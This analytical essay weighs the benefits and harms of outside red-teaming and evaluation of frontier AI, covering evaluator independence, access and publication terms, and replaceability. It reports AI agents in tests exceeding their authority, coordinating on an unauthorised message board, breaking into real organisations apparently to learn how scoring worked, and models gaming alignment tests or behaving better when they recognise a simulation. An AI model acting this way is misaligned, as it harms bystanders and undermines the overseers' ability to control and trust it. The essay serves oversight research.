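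If the gain is linear, *as*, each extra unit of speed is worth the same however fast the developer is going. The developer's best speed is then *ak*/2*c*, and the risk is *a*²*k*/4*c*². The risk rises in proportion to *k*, so by doubling *k* the testers have doubled the risk. Every case in the table starts from a speed of 2 and a risk of 4%. The table also includes a developer whose gain from speed levels off towards a ceiling.

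| What the developer gains from speed | Speed after *k* doubles | Risk after *k* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing it can act on; its speed is fixed | 2 | 2% |
| A gain that levels off (−*a*/*s*) | 2.5 | 3.2% |
| A logarithmic gain | 2.8 | 4% |
| A linear gain | 4 | 8% |

The formula for risk is invented, and nobody has measured which row best matches a real AI company. A company selling to a mature market might resemble the second row, while one that expects to gain enormously from being first might resemble the last. Either way, testers would do some good for a while, because a developer needs time to train and release something more dangerous.

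The argument depends on developers holding back models they consider unsafe, and there is some evidence that they do. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet its safety standard. If outsiders help fix such a model, the developer will probably release it when it otherwise wouldn't have. One expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted noted that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it leads someone to deploy a model that had been too risky to deploy. But if a developer is going to release a model next week whatever the testers find, repairing it before then reduces the risk without speeding up the release. The same work could therefore do harm or good, depending on whether the developer would have released the model anyway.

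### Bad news can slow a developer down

The calculation above assumes that a red teamer gives the developer better safeguards. But she may also discover that the existing safeguards don't work, and a developer that learns this has a reason to slow down.

Suppose the developer believes *k* is 200 when it is really 100, and its gain from speed is linear. It chooses a speed of 4, thinking the risk is 8% when it is really 16%. If a red teamer corrects this mistake, the developer slows to a speed of 2 and the true risk falls to 4%. With a logarithmic gain, the same correction would cut the true risk from 8% to 4%. So correcting an overconfident developer does the most good when the gain is linear, which is also when better safety knowledge does the most harm.

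Unfortunately, a weak test can also raise the risk, which is much worse than missing a flaw. If the developer rightly believes that *k* is 100, and a clean result from the test persuades it that *k* is 200, the true risk goes from 4% to 16% in the linear case.

Red teaming also helps only if the developer acts on the findings. The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe) argues that when researchers show a need for more safeguards, cautious companies add them and slow down while reckless ones carry on. The reckless companies then attract more investment, use their stronger models to do research faster, and take the lead. The post concedes that its weakest premise may be that cautious companies develop more slowly. If the argument holds anyway, it is a better reason to make safeguards compulsory, as the post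 recommends, than to stop the tests, because stopping them would not make reckless companies more careful.

Rivals also learn from published findings. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models states that compete to be first with a dangerous military technology. States that find out how capable their rivals are may compete less if they're far apart, or race harder if they're close. A public report that a new model has a unique capability might have either effect on AI companies.

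*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh that points to a similar trade-off. Two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a shared danger of disaster. They can keep racing forever if the danger is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Red teamers could therefore help sustain the race by making repairs that lower the danger, but they could also make a slower pace easier to agree on by revealing hidden capabilities. A researcher who wants development to slow down has some reason to prefer work that produces public findings over work that produces repairs for the developer.

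### Reassurance that testers never offered

A test can also reassure people more than the testers intended, as METR found after working with OpenAI and Anthropic. Some people thought METR was an auditor, and some apparently believed that it oversaw the companies and would raise the alarm about anything worrying. METR had to explain publicly that it hadn't audited GPT-4 or Claude or provided meaningful oversight, and it described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations.

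The terms of METR's testing were worse than most outsiders would have guessed. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that its results would inform the decision to release. METR, which was part of the Alignment Research Center when it tested GPT-4, also lacked the access that a proper evaluation required. It couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further to bring out particular abilities), and it never had the final version. OpenAI said that version had improved in ways relevant to the weaknesses METR's tests had found, such as the length of text it could handle.

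OpenAI had printed those last limitations in GPT-4's system card, and people misunderstood anyway, which is a problem for any tester who plans to protect herself with careful wording. Ren and colleagues found the same problem with benchmarks. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one version that its creators included only for comparison and that mostly tracks general ability. Prominent developers, including Google DeepMind, still often reported that version as a measure of safety. Ren and colleagues concluded that little or nothing makes others respect the limits that a benchmark's creators set.

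Impressive numbers can mislead even when they're accurate. Anthropic released a dataset of 38,961 attacks from one red-teaming exercise, but the testing may be less thorough than that number suggests. Feffer and colleagues note that some participants, working against the clock, kept attacking the model in the same area because it was easy to get harmful answers there. Crowds of testers with little time tend to neglect harder risks. Benchmark scores can mislead too. On R-Judge, a program that called every record unsafe without reading it would have scored higher than five of the 21 models that Wang, Han and colleagues could score.

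Feffer and colleagues studied public cases, the research literature and comments submitted to NIST, and concluded that the way people talk about red teaming does more to reassure regulators and other worried parties than to solve problems. Companies have a strong incentive to be able to say that outsiders tested their models. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey by Schuett and colleagues in which 98% of respondents agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models.

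A test can also reassure the developer's own staff. If a red teamer reports that a model lies in certain situations, the company may train it until it stops lying in those situations. The underlying cause may remain, with no visible sign of it. The expert whom 80,000 Hours quotes on pure safety gains also warned that such gains may hide evidence of later danger.

The best reply is that testers can and do correct the record. METR's statement was one such correction, and METR later told the public that Anthropic's evidence didn't support the company's claim about automated research. If outsiders with high standards had stayed away, the public would have had only the companies' accounts. It's also hard to point to a regulator who held back because a particular tester had taken part, so the size of the harm is unknown. But METR could correct the record because it is a well-known organisation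 with an audience. An individual contractor who has signed away the right to publish can't do much if a company makes her two weeks of work sound like an audit.

### Tests that hurt outsiders

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July, four days later, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August.

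OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research each published a report on the incident on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and the scoring gave them a reason to hack a real company.

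At the end of July, Anthropic also disclosed accidents in which two Claude models and an internal model breached three real organisations during tests with faulty set-ups, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google have disclosed breaches too.

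Outside testers aren't to blame for all of this. The Hugging Face break-in happened in OpenAI's own testing, so a researcher couldn't have prevented it by refusing to work for OpenAI. The accident at AISI bears most directly on her decision, because AISI is an outside tester, and one with considerable resources and expertise. In its hacking exercise in July, agents exceeded their authority in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, and some of their actions reached the real internet. If each run independently carried that same risk, a tester who did only 20 runs would have about an 82% chance of seeing at least one with an unauthorised action. She should therefore treat such an action as likely and plan for it.

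Defenders of such tests can argue that the agents would have behaved this way eventually, and it's better to find out while experts are watching than after millions of people have the model. AISI's exercise partly supports this argument, because investigators found no real harm and Anthropic tightened its controls afterwards. But AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the agents internet access, so some of the danger came from the test rather than from the model as customers would use it.

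Testers can remove most of that danger by keeping everything in simulation, as AISI did when it later tested GPT-6 Astra for supply-chain attacks. But models may recognise a simulation and behave better in it than they would elsewhere. Testers therefore have to give up some realism to protect outsiders, and they should be willing to give up more when the agent is more capable. Accidents also harm testing itself, since they led Anthropic to pause some outside cyber evaluations.

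### What testers owe to bystanders

Hugging Face never agreed to take part in a test of OpenAI's agents, and neither did the open-source maintainer whom another agent tried to deceive. The developer accepts the risk of a test because it expects to profit from a better model, and the tester accepts it for money or because she thinks the work is important. Bystanders don't choose the risk and may get nothing in return.

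Companies have weak incentives to protect these people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may not invest enough in preventing them, and that firms which spend heavily on reducing risk may lose ground to faster competitors. The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of how much this can matter. Suppose the developer would bear only a quarter of the damage from a disaster, so that *c* is a quarter of what it would be if the developer bore all of it. With a logarithmic gain from speed, the developer then accepts four times the risk, for instance 4% instead of 1%. With a linear gain, it accepts 16 times the risk. In both cases, making the developer pay for the damage reduces the risk, but more safety knowledge doesn't.

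One defence of imposing risk on bystanders is that they would agree to it if asked, because testing that makes a catastrophe less likely benefits everyone, including people who face a small extra chance of harm from the tests. This is reasonable for a test that slightly raises some minor risk to everyone in order to lower the risk of an epidemic. It is much less convincing when the agents break into one company's systems, particularly if the developer could have spent more on containment and learned nearly as much. Hugging Face, for example, could reasonably have said that it supported testing but wanted OpenAI to do it elsewhere.

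A tester should at least show that she couldn't have learned the same thing at less risk to outsiders. For a hacking exercise, this means agents shouldn't be able to reach any real system whose owner hasn't agreed, and someone who can stop the runs should watch them. If something gets out, the people affected need to know immediately, and the developer should pay for the damage, because it has the money and owns the model.

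Warning victims may be hard, because the tester's confidentiality agreement may require the developer's approval first. If her test starts attacking a hospital's network on a Saturday night, she can't wait until Monday for a company lawyer to decide whether she may call the hospital. Before the first run, she needs a contract that gives her the right to warn victims.

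## Can outside testers stay independent of the developer?

Outside testers are independent if they can reach a conclusion that the developer dislikes, and publish it, without losing anything they need. Few can, because the developer owns the model and so can choose who tests it, decide what they see, pay them and limit what they publish. The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI announced for their outside evaluators in late 2026 show how much of this control each company gave up.

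### Choice, access, money and publication

A developer that chooses its own tester can bias the result even if every tester is honest. Suppose five competent groups would put the chance that a model causes serious harm at 4%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 16%, and the developer can guess each group's estimate from its past work. A group drawn at random would say 10% on average, but the developer can choose the group it expects to say 4%, without anyone lying or applying pressure. Groups that want work next year also have a reason to become known as lenient. Experts have raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which both choose their own reviewers, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA.

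But a developer that wants the public to believe the result has a reason to pick a strict tester. METR said publicly in May 2026 that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, and in October Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

Access matters because testers can only report on what they have seen. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend on the company as well as the model. Testers who can only chat with the model can't learn, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use the model, or whether staff respond well when the monitoring raises an alarm.

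She also needs time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts how three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI at first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which is worth knowing in a discussion of conflicts of interest.)

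A developer can also stop giving testers access. AISI found Mythos 5 acting outside its authority, and Anthropic then didn't give AISI the next version before its release. Whatever the reason, other testers could conclude that they may lose access to the next model if they report problems.

A tester who depends on a developer's fees may soften a report to keep the customer, and one who relies on the developer's free computing power has a similar incentive.

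Even if a developer can't change a tester's mind, it can still veto her report, cut passages or delay publication until after the release. CNA reported that in the negotiations of autumn 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

### What Anthropic agreed to in October

Evaluators' terms have been improving. When METR tested GPT-4, it had no right to tell anyone outside OpenAI what it found. For its industry-wide risk report in early 2026, METR got the participating companies to agree that it could publish without their approval, although they still decided which confidential facts the report could include.

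On 14 October METR proposed principles for assessments like these. It asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on their access. It also proposed that evaluators who run experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question.

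Anthropic announced its own terms the next day. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

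Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic holds back the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share even this, after internal approval, when the question is important enough. An information barrier inside METR also prevents colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the six evaluators' work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it presumably also stops the six from asking most of their colleagues to check their reasoning on the most sensitive material.

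Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This gives Anthropic a reason to be careful about what it redacts, since readers will be suspicious if METR objects.

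Evaluators in the middle tier have similar publication rights but see less. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs approval to publish.

Anthropic says that evaluators of the most capable models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio doesn't have that freedom to publish, so its silence about a problem is weaker evidence than METR's that the problem doesn't exist, however good SecureBio's biologists are. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

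Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic invited METR, while a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. American national banks pay for their supervision through fees to the regulator, but this gives them no say over who comes.

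### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The access was real but narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

Apollo's six researchers will look for subversion, meaning a model working against the training or controls meant to keep it or its successors safe. They will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it when used inside the company, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code and data, as well as results from training runs, and will be able to question intermediate versions of models.

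But Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It promised not to withhold anything just because it would make the company look bad. That promise is useful, but Apollo will have trouble enforcing it, because almost anything about how a company trains its models could count as intellectual property.

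Apollo will publish two reports. Under its publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

What employees tell Apollo is harder to publish. Suppose an engineer says that her team switched off a monitor for a week during training. Apollo can publish this if it can confirm it independently, perhaps from the logs. Otherwise, OpenAI must formally attest that it's true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

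The engineer may be unable to reach Apollo in confidence. OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to the NPR story carried by WNYC. That defeats much of the purpose of private interviews, because an employee who already has her manager's approval is less likely to have something to report.

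METR's agreement with OpenAI concerns misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, examine intermediate versions of the model and the records of OpenAI's monitoring, and look for failures that the company's own tests missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed in October. METR works at the two companies on quite different terms, so its two assessments may not go equally deep.

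Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests and judge how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets rewarded without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work and was glad OpenAI was getting the help.

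| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and model behaviour | Less access than METR | More limited than METR's |
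| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models subvert safety measures | Agreed claims, models, periods and staff | Two reports, after redaction; may explain the effect of the cuts |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | That run only, in the first phase | After redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; approved models, documents and researchers | After redaction of confidential information |
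| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Some findings, as the work proceeds |

### The objections from former OpenAI staff

Mowshowitz notes that former OpenAI safety researchers found these conditions unacceptable. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed in October, argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors really get an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". An assessor with a specific job can answer the question she was given, but she may never learn that another question mattered more.

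Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same point about conversations with staff, who can tell assessors what they are missing. She also noted that none of the assessors can read employees' messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. Messages written before an assessment can be more candid than an interview.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, those that matter most for the safety claims under assessment. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a way to get statements from the company about things they learned informally. Both sides seem to agree that the access is limited, but they disagree about whether it's a reasonable start or a retreat from what Altman promised in September.

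In October, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, which made some people more suspicious. All three later said they worried that the company was backing away from embedded evaluation. Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

Their worry doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed them. OpenAI rejects the criticism of the evaluation programme, and a company can have many reasons for firing someone. But outside assessors depend heavily on employees who know which records exist and what they mean. If those employees think being too helpful could get them fired, assessors may get worse answers without knowing it. A contract that protects only the assessor doesn't remove this risk.

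### Money and other business

METR has gone further than most evaluators in avoiding developers' money. It refuses payment from the companies, and it accepts no donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. Donations from foundations and individuals provide most of its funding, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small amount. METR discloses any conflict of interest that it can't remove.

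METR uses the companies' free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so it would be less able to do this other work if a developer took them away. Donors can influence an evaluator too. Someone who gives money to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe may prefer alarming results, and a sceptic could reasonably ask whether this affects METR's work. But in May METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating dangerous research, though it criticised the company's evidence. This is some reason to think METR doesn't just tell worried donors what they expect.

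Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. It does paid evaluation work through its AI business, Faculty, but it also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude, and said Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use it. Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on evaluation fees, but if its evaluators found that Claude was dangerous, their finding would damage a product that their colleagues help to sell.

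That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own demand that evaluators have no financial or operational dependence on it. A similar problem arose with accountants, and since 2002 American law has barred firms that audit a public company from also selling it many kinds of consulting. Accenture could still be a useful red teamer, because if it shows how to break a safeguard, Anthropic can repeat the attack to check that it works. Its conflict of interest matters much more when it reports that it found nothing or gives an opinion about whether a risk is acceptable.

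An evaluator can have a conflict of interest even without a fee. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could do more good by not selling. If so, its founders gave up a great deal of money to stay separate, which is some evidence of good motives. But an evaluator whose owners might one day sell to the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

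### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

No experiment has tested who should choose and pay AI evaluators, but a good one has tested this for pollution auditors. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, plants with a high potential to pollute had to have an annual environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test what would happen if plants no longer chose and paid their auditors.

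Researchers randomly put 233 of 473 plants under a new auditing system for two years. The other 240 kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Under the new system, each plant was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers remeasured the pollution at some of these plants, so an auditor who invented a reading could be caught. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

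Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They said that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, such as soot and dust, when about 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

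Many of the auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly when the plant hadn't hired it. So the results didn't just reflect a difference between honest and dishonest firms. Auditors still got paid under the new system, which suggests that the problem is less payment than needing the audited company's goodwill to get the next job.

METR takes no fee from developers, but they still decide whether to invite it back. On the evidence from Gujarat, refusing payment solves only part of the problem. Even without a law requiring audits, developers could pay into a common fund and let a body they don't control assign the evaluators, as in Gujarat. This would also help evaluators who don't have METR's donors.

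The comparison has limits. The researchers changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, so the effect of each is unknown. Gujarat's auditors also sold a cheap service to plants that often wanted only a certificate, whereas METR has a strong interest in protecting its reputation. A second auditor can remeasure the smoke from a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but there is no agreed limit for the risk that an AI system escapes human control, and no instrument for measuring it. Honest evaluators can therefore disagree widely, which gives the developer more room to choose among them. Outsiders can check an evaluator's judgement only if they can see the evidence behind it.

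### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November showed how difficult such a check can be. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A large enough speedup could cause extreme and dangerous capabilities to appear suddenly. Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to internal data, including results for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, as well as interviews with staff.

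The project was an early test of deep access, but not strictly of the October terms, because it had started earlier and separately. Anthropic also had a broader right to redact, which let it remove any non-public information, according to the German translation of METR's report that uncutnews.ch published as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and to say whether Anthropic had used this right and whether the results depended significantly on the redacted information.

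METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. METR thought much of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's heavy use of AI in its own research, and it found no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months.

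Some of the evidence is public. One measure was an index Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark results into a single score, which had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions limited how METR could convey more detailed estimates of the acceleration. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

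METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders with other expertise might have been able to help, but METR wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

METR reached its own verdict, which was uncomfortable for a company whose chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down. Anthropic was also preparing to go public that same month. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that METR had complete independence and that many of its conclusions matched his own. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but perhaps not by much, since investors may like to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast as before. A harder test of METR's independence would be a finding that could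 stop Anthropic from selling a model.

### The developers' reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A report that explains exactly how testers got a model to help with a weapon could teach others to do the same. Details of computing power and training are also commercially valuable, and an evaluator that works for several companies could leak them by accident.

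McCandlish gave another reason for the redactions, and it should carry some weight with people who fear rapid progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That would worsen the danger METR warned about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off that Anthropic is still weighing.

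The same facts are often dangerous, commercially valuable and essential for judging the risk. McCandlish mentioned both the commercial sensitivity and the danger. A reader can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction, and the company that benefits from the secrecy decides what to redact. An evaluator can help by saying, for each important redaction, what kind of information is missing and whether she thinks the reason is good. The October terms allow METR to do most of that.

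A second group could also review the unredacted evidence under the same duty of secrecy and report whether it agrees with the first. Its role would be like that of the engineers who measured the pollution again in Gujarat. The developer would give up little extra secrecy. The second group should have different donors and views about AI from the first, and ideally someone other than the developer would choose it.

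### Why verdicts aren't enough

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the public needs the evidence itself. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in her own name, six weeks before the November report. She writes that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A model that does well on a company's alignment tests may only have learned to do well on the tests. She also writes that companies' statements about these risks are mostly too vague for an evaluator to confirm or disprove.

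She therefore thinks it's too early to talk mainly of auditing and verifying. An accountant can verify a balance sheet because there are rules about what belongs in one. Evaluators of AI risk don't have such rules, so they should work more like scientists, who form hypotheses, look for ways to test them and show others as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means.

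Cotra expects three benefits from publishing evaluations in detail. Companies would learn from each other how to manage the risk, in enough detail to try it on their own systems. They rarely learn this privately because sharing details with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry could join the discussion. They stand to lose from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees do from faster development. The public could also judge the evaluators' work. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, a careful investigation looks the same as a careless one, and a company can more easily get away with hiring a friendly group.

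The first benefit she names is close to what McCandlish fears, which is that rivals will read the details and copy them. The benefit and the fear needn't conflict when the details concern safety. If Anthropic finds a better way to catch a model that disobeys, OpenAI does little harm by copying it, though a safer company might allow itself to go faster. Copying details of what speeds up research could do more harm. The November assessment was about what speeds up research, so it was an unusually hard case for openness. An assessment of a company's monitoring should be able to publish much more.

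Cotra concedes that full transparency isn't possible. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR published an appendix on its methods but left out its code and the prompts for its AI agents. She still thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the findings about as well as she could. METR said its November report didn't meet this standard. It found that AI research at Anthropic had probably doubled its pace, but readers who didn't already trust METR had little way to check the report's most important part.

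## Does it matter who does the work if someone else would do it anyway?

Suppose a researcher thinks the terms Apollo accepted from OpenAI are too weak and turns down a similar offer. The developer will probably ask someone else. If that person does the same work, the researcher's refusal prevents very little harm. But by the same reasoning, accepting would have done very little good, because the other person would have found the same flaws. People often cite only the half of this argument that supports what they already wanted to do.

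The argument depends on a researcher's replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if she declined. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The surgeon's counterfactual impact is less than 100 lives, since another surgeon would probably have taken her job and saved many of the same patients.

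### What one tester adds

Let *B* be the good the researcher would do if the place would otherwise stay empty, for instance by getting flaws fixed. Let *H* be the harm she would do in the same situation, for instance by lending credibility to a company she thinks should slow down. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone else would take the place if she declined, and that he would find 70% of the flaws she would find but lend the developer just as much credibility.

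If she declines, the public can still expect 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, of the benefit, so she adds 0.44*B* by accepting. The developer has a 0.8 chance of getting the same credibility without her, so she adds only 0.2*H* of harm. Accepting is better when 0.44*B* is greater than 0.2*H*, that is, when *B* is greater than about 0.45*H*. If she ignored the replacement, she would accept only when *B* was greater than *H*.

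The replacement makes accepting easier to justify here because his testing would be worse than hers but his endorsement would be just as good. In general, if *p* is the chance of a replacement, *q* the share of her benefit *B* that he would provide, and *r* the share of her harm *H* that he would cause, she should accept when *B*(1 − *pq*) is greater than *H*(1 − *pr*). When *q* and *r* are equal, the possible replacement makes her choice matter less but doesn't change which option is better, so she only has to compare *B* with *H*.

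| Tester | Chance of a replacement | His share of her benefit | His share of her harm | She adds | Accept if *B* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.8 | 70% | 100% | 0.44*B* and 0.2*H* | 0.45*H* |
| Scarce specialist | 0.2 | 30% | 100% | 0.94*B* and 0.8*H* | 0.85*H* |
| Routine contractor | 0.95 | 95% | 100% | 0.10*B* and 0.05*H* | 0.51*H* |
| Well-known critic of the company | 0.8 | 70% | 25% | 0.44*B* and 0.8*H* | 1.82*H* |

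The specialist might be one of a handful of people who can judge whether a model's advice on viruses would really work. Without her, nearly all the good and most of the harm that her work appears to do would not happen, so she has to think hard about both. The contractor's decision changes little. The critic has the most reason to refuse, since the developer would gain far more from her name than from her replacement's.

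All these figures are invented, and the results depend on which harm she fears. If she fears that her repairs will help sell the product, a less able replacement would do less of that harm as well as less good. His shares of the benefit and the harm would then be about equal, and she would again need *B* to be greater than *H*.

A researcher can ask the developer whom it would approach if she declined, but she shouldn't rely too much on the answer. The company has a reason to overstate how much it needs her while recruiting her and to understate it while negotiating her terms.

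### The replacement's other work

The calculation so far leaves out what she and the replacement would otherwise do. Suppose *B* is 50 and *H* is 60 on the same scale. Accepting then adds 22 of good and 12 of harm, a net gain of 10. If she gives up research worth 15 to take the job, that gain alone is too small to justify accepting. But accepting also frees the replacement to do something else in the 80% of cases where he exists. If that work is worth 10, it adds 8, and the total of 18 is more than she gave up. If he would instead help the company train bigger models, though, freeing him would do harm.

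If a safety researcher turns down a red-teaming job, the person who takes it instead may leave a job that also needs filling. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) calls this the "Iteration Effect". Because each person who moves leaves a place for someone else, comparing the researcher with one replacement isn't enough. Tracing the whole chain is hopeless in practice, but it probably ends either with a job that nobody fills or with someone who enters the field from outside. If the researcher joins the supply of testers, one more useful job somewhere may be filled. But a developer with more candidates to choose from can also offer worse terms.

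How much a researcher's decision to take part matters depends largely on whether skill or access is scarce. If few people have the skill, the developer may have to leave the work undone when she declines. If the developer offers only a few places and many qualified people want them, someone else will probably take hers. Skill also makes less difference in short tests, because an excellent tester may not have time in four business days to find what a good one would miss.

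If a strict evaluator declines, the developer may also replace her with a lenient one, whose report could do more harm than hers would. This gives her a further reason to accept.

### Parfit's mistakes in moral mathematics

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether it matters what one person does when others would bring about the same result. The British philosopher Derek Parfit devoted a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to what he called five mistakes in moral mathematics. One was to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves.

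Parfit's First Rescue Mission, which Carter retells in *Dilemmas*, shows what goes wrong when I count my share of what a group achieves. Rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people can lift them out by standing on a platform that uses their combined weight. I can be one of the four, or I can go elsewhere and save ten other people by myself. If I go, a fifth person will take my place on the platform. My share of the miners' rescue would be 25 lives, which is more than ten. But 100 people survive if I join it, and 110 survive if I leave. I should leave, because I can be replaced on the platform but not elsewhere.

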